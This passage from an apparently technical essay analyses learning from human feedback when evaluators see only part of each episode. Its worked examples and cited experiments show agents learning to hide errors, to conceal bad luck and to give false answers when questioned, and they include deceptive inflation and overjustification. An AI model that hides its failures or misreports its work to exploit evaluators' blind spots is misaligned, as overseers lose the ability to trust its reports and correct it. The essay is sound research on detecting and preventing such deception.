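and finds a = b = 3. It recovers the symmetry without having assumed it.

A learner with the correct belief of ½ would do worse here. Its vectors (½, ½) and (1, 1) lie on one line, so its model covers the true one but isn't complete, and every a and b that add up to 6 fit the ratings. The engineer can fix this by restricting the allowed weights to a = b. One nonzero rating is then enough for the learner to get the right answer, whatever belief it assumes about the east room.

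The assumption that the person doesn't care which room is tidy is essential. Suppose they value the east room at 4 and the west room at 2. Their ratings would still be 3, 6 and 0, and the learner that assumed 0.9 would still conclude that both rooms are worth 3. Its model would exclude the true values, and it couldn't detect this from the ratings.

The learner's error was harmless partly because it concerned only the split between the rooms. If the learner had instead assumed believed strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 after the first message, which add up to 1.2 rather than 1, the equations would give a = 2 and b = 4. The learner would then prefer the west room for no good reason. A symmetry keeps errors about things the person doesn't care about from affecting the inferred return function, but other errors still distort it.

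In this example, comparisons work as well as ratings, because the message that neither room is tidy provides a reference point with a known return of zero. Lang and Forré describe the models in their own symmetry example as balanced, meaning they can represent a constant shift. However, the reward functions they allow exclude the constants, so the general argument for comparisons doesn't apply to that example as written.

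### Taking the features from a foundation model

Covering lets us start with a very large set of features and hope that the person's own features are linear combinations of these. Lang and Forré propose to get such a set from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These representations are long lists of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. A network trained on a great deal of human writing may well represent most things people care about and much of what people tend to conclude from what they see.

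A learner of this kind needs two vectors from the network: λ̂(ξ), which represents the full trajectory, and ε̂(o), which represents what the person believes after seeing their part of it. The learner fits weights R̂ so that ε̂(o) · R̂ predicts the person's ratings or choices, and then scores each trajectory by λ̂(ξ) · R̂. An ordinary reward model in RLHF also applies learned weights to a language model's internal representations, but it uses the same kind of vector to learn from the person's choices and to score the agent.

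The proposal assumes that a linear translation from the network's features to the person's exists. Suppose the network represents "tidy" and "nothing broken" separately, but the person values only the combination. Each feature alone must add nothing to the return, so both weights would have to be zero, and then the combination would add nothing either. The network would need to represent the combination too. If its concepts are very different from a person's, a faithful translation might be too long and complicated for any matrix to express.

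The same translation also has to work for beliefs. A capable network that reads the person's log may infer more from it than the person does, and its representation would then encode the network's beliefs instead of the person's. In installation case A with r = 1, a person who sees an empty log assigns probability ½ to a hidden failure and expects a return of −3. (The calculations from here on are not in the papers.) Suppose the learner is given that quitting at once returns 0, but uses the network's better-informed probability of 0.9 for the hidden failure. It will infer a return of −3/0.9 = −3.33 for the hidden failure instead of −6.

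The other ambiguous log leads to the same wrong answer, so the learner's results are consistent. The learner then assigns a value of 1 − 3.33 = −2.33 to a hidden failure after installing the drivers, compared with −4 for a visible one. If it values both kinds of success correctly and installation works half the time, its values favor an agent that hides its errors. To avoid this, developers would have to get the network to represent how the person draws inferences from the log, including the weaknesses in those inferences.

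Even with a perfect translation, the network's features must form a complete model. Adding features makes it easier to cover the person's model but harder to achieve completeness. If the trajectory vectors span 4,000 dimensions and the learner can't rule out any weights, the believed vectors must span at least 4,000 dimensions. Some features may never appear in a person's beliefs, such as a kind of security flaw that only the network understands. The ratings can't determine the weight of such a feature unless other features always accompany it in a fixed proportion. Removing the feature would solve that problem, but if the person cares about its consequences, the remaining features might no longer cover the person's values.

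A feature that represents what the person believes is especially likely to cause trouble. For example, a network that models people may represent both whether a backup works and whether the person thinks it works. The trajectory vectors for these two features are (1, 1) for a working backup, (0, 0) for a failure the person notices and (0, 1) for one they don't notice. But the two strengths are always equal in the person's believed vector, because nobody can think that the backup failed while also thinking that it works. Someone who gives the backup a probability of ½ of working, for instance, has the believed vector (½, ½).

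All believed vectors therefore lie on one line, and (0, 1) is not on it. If a working backup is worth 4 to the person, the true weights of 4 and 0 fit the ratings, but so do 0 and 4, which reward the agent for making the person believe the backup works. Plain gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at 2 and 2. An unnoticed failure then gets a return of 2 and a noticed one gets 0, so the learned weights favor an agent that conceals the failure.

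The developers could instead tell the person that the backup failed and that, at the time, the person believed it had worked. The person then judges the vector (0, 1) and rates it at 0, which gives the second feature a weight of zero. This resembles showing evaluators a few trajectories in full, but the developers don't have to observe a real agent producing such an episode. They need the person to judge the description as they would judge the real event.

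Engineers can compute the network's vectors for many trajectories and observations in advance and test whether the believed vectors span the others. They can't test covering this way, because it depends on the person's own features and beliefs. If no weights fit the ratings, the model doesn't cover the person's model, but a good fit is only weak evidence of covering when there are thousands of weights.

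Lang and Forré argue for the approach theoretically and call for empirical tests, but nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026. The experiments on the two installation problems gave the learner the exact belief matrix, so they skipped the difficult step of extracting beliefs from a network. The earlier proposal *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) also models what annotators know and how well they judge, but it does this by adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for their choices, so it doesn't test whether a network's internal features can stand in for a person's beliefs. In a first test, researchers could show volunteers the installation logs, fit the weights to their judgements, and check whether the learned returns are lower for hidden failures than for visible ones.

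## What the ambiguity does to a trained policy

An error in the learned return function does harm only if it changes what the agent does. A learner that ignores the hidden part of each episode trains the agent on the wrong function, while one that models it correctly may still have to choose among several functions that fit the data equally well. Lang and colleagues analyse both learners, and the two problems are closely related.

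### What the naive learner maximises

Suppose each trajectory always produces the same observations, and write o(x) for what the person sees of trajectory x. When they choose between x and y, their log-odds are β times (B·G)(o(x)) − (B·G)(o(y)). The naive learner thinks the person saw everything, so it takes this difference in expected returns for G(x) − G(y). Holding y fixed and varying x, it recovers

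G_obs(x) = (B·G)(o(x))

up to a constant. This naively learned return scores a trajectory by how good it looks. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories that the policy π produces. Lang and colleagues show that the same thing happens in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

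Take installation case A after the agent has installed the drivers, with the earlier numbers: a success probability of ½, a penalty r = 1 for hiding a failure and a suspicion p_H = ½. The agent's three options have these values:

| Action | True value | Value under G_obs |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary command | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| command that hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| quit | 1 | −2 |

Both commands succeed equally often, and a success looks the same either way. The choice between them therefore depends only on how a failure looks. A visible failure has a return of −4, and after a hidden one the person expects 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding looks better when the second number is higher, which means when

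p_H < 5/(5 + r).

The threshold is 0.83 for r = 1, so a person who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as quitting still rewards the agent for hiding its errors. The threshold falls to 0.2 for r = 20. Lang and colleagues varied r and p_H in their simulations, and the naive learner switched commands exactly where the formula predicts.

More suspicion doesn't always help a naive learner find the best policy. If CUDA installs less than a third of the time, the agent should quit after installing the drivers. Quitting always produces the log that arouses suspicion, while hiding errors produces that log when the installation fails and a much better one when it succeeds. Hiding errors therefore scores higher than quitting under G_obs however suspicious the person is, so a naive learner never teaches the agent to quit. When suspicion is above the threshold, it teaches the agent to attempt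 the installation without hiding errors, even though quitting would be better.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two kinds of failure. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero otherwise, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero otherwise. Averaging these errors over the trajectories of a policy π gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), respectively.

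A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. In the table above, the command that hides errors fails half the time. When it fails, the person expects a return of −2, but the actual return is −5. Its average overestimation is therefore 1.5, compared with zero for the ordinary command. This is deceptive inflation whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

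Overjustification occurs, for example, when the success probability is 0.1 and the suspicion is 0.9. Quitting is worth 1 but appears to the person to be worth −4.4. The ordinary command is worth −2.5 and appears so, because the person sees exactly what happened. The naive learner therefore prefers the ordinary command, and the agent gives up 3.5 of return to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on what they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

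Their theorem applies when observations are deterministic. Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and let π̂ be one that maximises J_obs but not J. Then π̂ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*, so these are the only ways the naive learner can fail.

The proof takes a few lines. For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging this over a policy's trajectories gives

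Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

From π* to π̂, J_obs goes up and J goes down, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must therefore increase too, which requires Ē⁺ to go up or Ē⁻ to go down. An increase in both Ē⁺ and J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a decrease in both Ē⁻ and J is overjustification.

The condition that π* doesn't maximise J_obs excludes ties. At r = 1 and p_H = 5/6, the ordinary command and the one that hides errors both have a value of 3.5 under G_obs. Hiding errors raises the overestimation error but not J_obs, and neither command is ever underestimated, so neither definition applies. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this condition, and the tie is a counterexample to that version.

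The theorem classifies failures, but it doesn't predict how often they happen or how much return they lose. It also gives no way to tell from the evaluators' errors alone whether a policy is good. Suppose actions a, b, c and d have returns of 4, −10, 3 and 1, with a and b looking alike and c and d looking alike. (The structure is from Lang and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.) A person who thinks the members of each pair equally likely expects −3 from the first pair and 2 from the second. If d occasionally ends in b by accident, the naive learner picks c. The person underrates c, but a would still have been the better choice. In another of their examples, the naive learner picks the best action and the person overrates it. An audit that found evaluators overrating or underrating an agent would therefore not show whether a better policy was available.

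### Hiding bad luck

The agent can also mislead people about things it didn't cause. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an episode starts at random in one of several states, including a bad state a and a good state b that look the same. From b, the agent always moves to a visible neutral state c. From a, it can go straight to c or pass through b first, which earns a little more reward but takes one more step.

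Let the rewards of a, b and c be −4, 1 and 0, with γ = ½. (These numbers are not in the paper.) An agent that starts in a and passes through b gets −4 + ½ = −3.5, and the person can infer the bad start from the longer delay. Going straight to c gets −4, but the episode looks like one that started in b. If the person thinks the two starts are equally likely, they expect a return of ½ · (−4) + ½ · 1 = −1.5. The naive learner therefore gives up half a point of real return to conceal a bad start. If the signs of the rewards are reversed, the learner gets a higher estimate from the person by revealing a good start.

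Evaluators cannot always avoid these problems by choosing differently, for instance by punishing every log that might conceal something. Suppose actions a, b and c normally lead to outcomes with returns of 0, 1 and 3, the outcomes of b and c look the same to the evaluator, and choosing c leads to the outcome of a 10 percent of the time. The agent should choose c, which has an expected return of 2.7. But whatever rule the evaluator follows, the naive learner gives the normal outcomes of b and c the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a, the agent prefers b, because b always produces the higher-scoring outcome. If it is lower, the agent prefers a. No way of answering the comparisons makes c the unique best choice.

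### When the person knows the policy

The error averages to zero if the person knows exactly which policy the agent follows, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly, like the expert who compares two agents. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) equals J(π) in this case.

In case A, a person who knows that the agent always uses the command that hides errors expects a return of −5 when the log reports only the drivers. They therefore correctly value the policy at ½ · 11 + ½ · (−5) = 3. If the agent hid errors in some episodes and quit in others, the person would misjudge single episodes, but these misjudgments would cancel out.

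The result requires the person's beliefs to change with the policy. A single belief matrix can't represent this, because what a log means depends on whether the agent quits or hides failures. The policy keeps changing during training, so evaluators who learned what a log usually meant last month may misread it now.

### The naive answer is one of many

A learner that knows B avoids the naive learner's mistaken assumption, but it may still arrive at the same return function. (The argument in this part is not in the papers.) Suppose the observations are deterministic and the person believes only in trajectories that fit what they saw. All trajectories behind a given log have the same G_obs, namely the return that the person expects after that log. The average of G_obs under the person's belief is therefore that same number, and

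B·G_obs = B·G.

So G_obs − G lies in ker B. If some reward function produces G_obs, then G_obs is feedback-compatible, and a learner given B has no evidence against it.

This happens in case A when the person is equally suspicious of both ambiguous logs. The ambiguity there includes a trade between the returns of hidden failures and the returns of quitting, which we measured earlier by u. The true function has u = 0 and G_obs has u = 5 + r. With r = 1, any u above 2 makes hiding look best.

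In case B the ambiguity is zero, so no reward function on states can produce G_obs. This probably explains a small discrepancy in Lang and colleagues' experiments. Their formula predicts that the naive learner skips the NumPy installation once the person's trust in a silent success, p_D, exceeds a threshold, which is 0.3 for r = 1 and a success probability of ½. In four of the settings they tried, the learner chose the verbose option when the formula predicts skipping. The learner fitted a reward to each state, so it could only approximate G_obs. A least-squares approximation with state rewards raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.48, and settings with p_D between these values would show this disagreement.

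### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Some ambiguities make no difference to the agent. Adding an element G′ of the ambiguity to G changes each policy's value by the average of G′ over that policy's trajectories. If this average is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

If the average differs between policies, the consequences are as bad as they could be. Take any policy π̂, and find another policy with a different average of G′. The ambiguity is a linear space, so it also contains every positive and negative multiple of G′. By adding a large enough multiple with the right sign, we get a feedback-compatible return function under which the other policy beats π̂ by as much as we like. There is no middle case. Either all feedback-compatible functions rank the policies in the same way, or every policy has unlimited regret under some of them, where regret is the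 value lost compared with the best policy. (This statement is not in the papers, though Lang and colleagues do say that the ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret.)

In the gamble, the compatible returns of x, y and z are (2.485, 0.693 + t, 0.693 − t), and the safe action is worth 1.5t − 0.896 more than the gamble. The agent's regret therefore grows without limit as t falls if it plays safe, and as t rises if it gambles. If the agent instead chooses between producing x for certain and an action that leads to y or z with equal probability, the second action is worth 0.693 for every t, so the unknown t no longer affects any decision.

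Hidden facts cause trouble when the agent can influence them. In the changed example, the person's belief about the hidden part is right whatever the agent does, so J_obs equals J for every policy. The ambiguity is therefore harmless, and the naive learner would have done just as well.

For a fixed true return function, an agent can lose at most the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and it can lose all of that. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, where a and c look the same and b is recognisable. If the true returns of a, b and c are 0, 3 and 4, and the person thinks a and c are equally likely, they expect 2 from the ambiguous observation. Returns of 4, 3 and 0 would fit their choices just as well. A learner that infers these returns picks a, which is actually the worst action. The paper proves that, whatever the true returns are, some return function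 compatible with the person's choices ranks a highest.

### When knowing the beliefs makes things worse

A learner with the correct model of the person can do worse than one without it. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, actions a and b look the same and have the same return, say 1, while c is recognisable and has a return of 2. The naive learner, which lacks the correct model, still assigns the correct return to all three actions and picks c.

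The learner that knows B considers more return functions than the naive learner does. If the person thinks a and b are equally likely, returns of 1 + t for a and 1 − t for b fit the person's choices for every t. When t is above 1, a looks best, and when t is below −1, b looks best. Either case leads to a worse policy than the naive learner's.

The naive learner did well here because it gives the same score to everything that looks alike, and a and b happened to be equally good. In the gamble, the same rule sets t to zero and the learner recommends the wrong action. With a correct belief model, the learner can determine which return functions remain possible, but it still needs a criterion for choosing one.

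### Acting cautiously

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that act conservatively when several return functions remain possible, and leave the design of such algorithms to future work. One candidate is to choose the policy with the best worst case. (The calculations in this part are not in the papers.)

In the gamble, with the return of x fixed at 2.485, an agent that plays safe one time in three produces x, y and z equally often. Its value is 1.290 for every t, because any gain from y cancels the loss from z. If the agent plays safe more or less often, its value has no lower limit as t varies. The guaranteed value of 1.290 is a little below the safe action's true value of 1.386.

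The same rule gives a strange recommendation in case A. In one example, every suspicion is ½, the person believes that half of all successes come from the command that hides errors, and the probability of success is ½. The cautious agent installs the drivers, then uses the ordinary command 40 percent of the time, hides errors 40 percent of the time and quits the other 20 percent. This guarantees a value of 2.8, compared with 3.5 for always using the ordinary command. The agent hides errors because it can only guarantee a value by matching its behavior to the person's beliefs, and this person believes that it often hides them.

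Limits on the possible returns make caution more useful. Suppose the developers know that no return in the gamble is below zero, again with x at 2.485. Then t must lie between −0.693 and 0.693. An agent that always gambles may still be taking the wrong action, but it loses at most 0.144 compared with playing safe. The limit on returns has to come from knowledge about the person's values.

### Paying for some full observations

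Full views of a few well-chosen trajectories can remove the ambiguity (see the discussion of feedback formats), but they are expensive. Lang and colleagues cite Mallen and Belrose (2024) on the best balance between expensive, high-quality judgements and cheap, low-quality ones. However, cheap judgements can't replace expensive ones in directions where the cheap ones contain no information.

In the gamble, a learner that uses only full views needs about 1,120 comparisons, half between x and y and half between y and z, to establish by two standard errors that the safe action is better. Even with unlimited additional comparisons based on partial views, it still needs about 680 comparisons in which the person sees y and z in full. (These figures are not in the papers.)

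The fully visible episodes must also resemble the others. If the agent can tell which episodes evaluators will inspect, it can limit its hidden errors to the rest. The full views would then show how bad a hidden failure is, but not how often the agent produces one. A learned return function that correctly penalises hidden failures would still discourage them in training, as long as the training algorithm computes the return from the full trajectory, not the log.

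### Asking the AI

The agent often has information that the evaluator can't see, so the evaluator could ask for it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a similar problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". They wanted a model that predicts future observations to report what it knows about the world that produces them. Lang and colleagues note that truthful answers would bring the evaluator closer to full observability and might remove the need to model the evaluator's beliefs. But developers would have to query the network's beliefs and translate its concepts into human ones, which Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

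The agent's answers are also observations, and the agent controls them. Lang and colleagues leave this out of their model, in which observations depend only on the state of the environment. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

In case A, suppose the evaluator asks after each episode whether the agent hid a failure, and believes the answer. (This calculation is not in the papers.) If the agent hides a failure and says no, the evaluator concludes that the agent quit and expects a return of 1 instead of −2. The evaluator then values the command that hides errors at ½ · 11 + ½ · 1 = 6, up from 4.5 without the question, while its true value is still 3. Here, the evaluator would do better to ignore the answers than to trust them. If the agent always says no and the evaluator knows this, the answer adds no information and the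 ambiguity is unchanged.

So questioning helps only if something other than the evaluators' approval keeps the answers honest. Developers might check a sample of answers against full observations, but then they would again have to collect full observations.

### Evidence from trained models

Experiments have produced policies that look better than they are. Lang and Forré describe an early case from 2017, in which Amodei, Christiano and Ray trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using judgements from people who watched videos. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and some evaluators gave positive feedback because they thought it was holding the ball. The videos lacked depth information, which a second camera would have supplied.

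Two studies from 2024 replaced the human evaluator with a program. Cloud and colleagues used an overseer that couldn't distinguish an agent reaching a good target, a diamond, from one reaching a bad target, a ghost. In the baseline condition, the agent learned to approach the ghost. In Denison and colleagues' study, a language model altered a file without the evaluator detecting it, so the evaluator judged a checklist complete. Because researchers decide what a simulated evaluator can see, the cause of the error is clear, but these studies don't show how often a person would have noticed it.

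Wen and colleagues (2024) had people with limited time or expertise judge a language model's answers to questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, these people thought the model performed better than it did. If a correct answer has a return of 1 and a wrong one a return of 0, and evaluators either approve or reject each answer, then the average overestimation error Ē⁺ is the fraction of answers that are wrong but approved. The result is therefore close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The match isn't exact, because people who lack the time or skill to check an answer may misjudge it even when they can see all of it. This case is covered by Lang and Forré's model, which allows a person's beliefs about a trajectory's features to be wrong even when they can see the whole trajectory.

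Lang and colleagues also cite the 2024 system card for o1, in which OpenAI reports that the model sometimes knowingly gave false information or omitted something important. This is weaker evidence about feedback, because the behaviour could have causes other than evaluators missing something.

All of these models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the experiments are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how common it is now. They also show only that evaluators, human or simulated, made wrong judgements and that training exploited those judgements. None of the experiments measured the ambiguity. To do that, researchers would have to record what the evaluators believed about the hidden part of each episode, then check whether more than one return function fits both the beliefs and the choices.

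The simulated evaluators are the easiest place to start, because researchers can specify the evaluators' beliefs exactly. If an overseer can never tell a diamond from a ghost, the two are like y and z in the gamble, and even a learner with a perfect model of the overseer would have no reason to prefer the diamond. If the overseer sometimes learned which the agent had reached, the same learner could recover both returns, while a naive learner might still send the agent to the ghost. Running both learners on both versions would show how much harm comes from the wrong model and how much from missing information.
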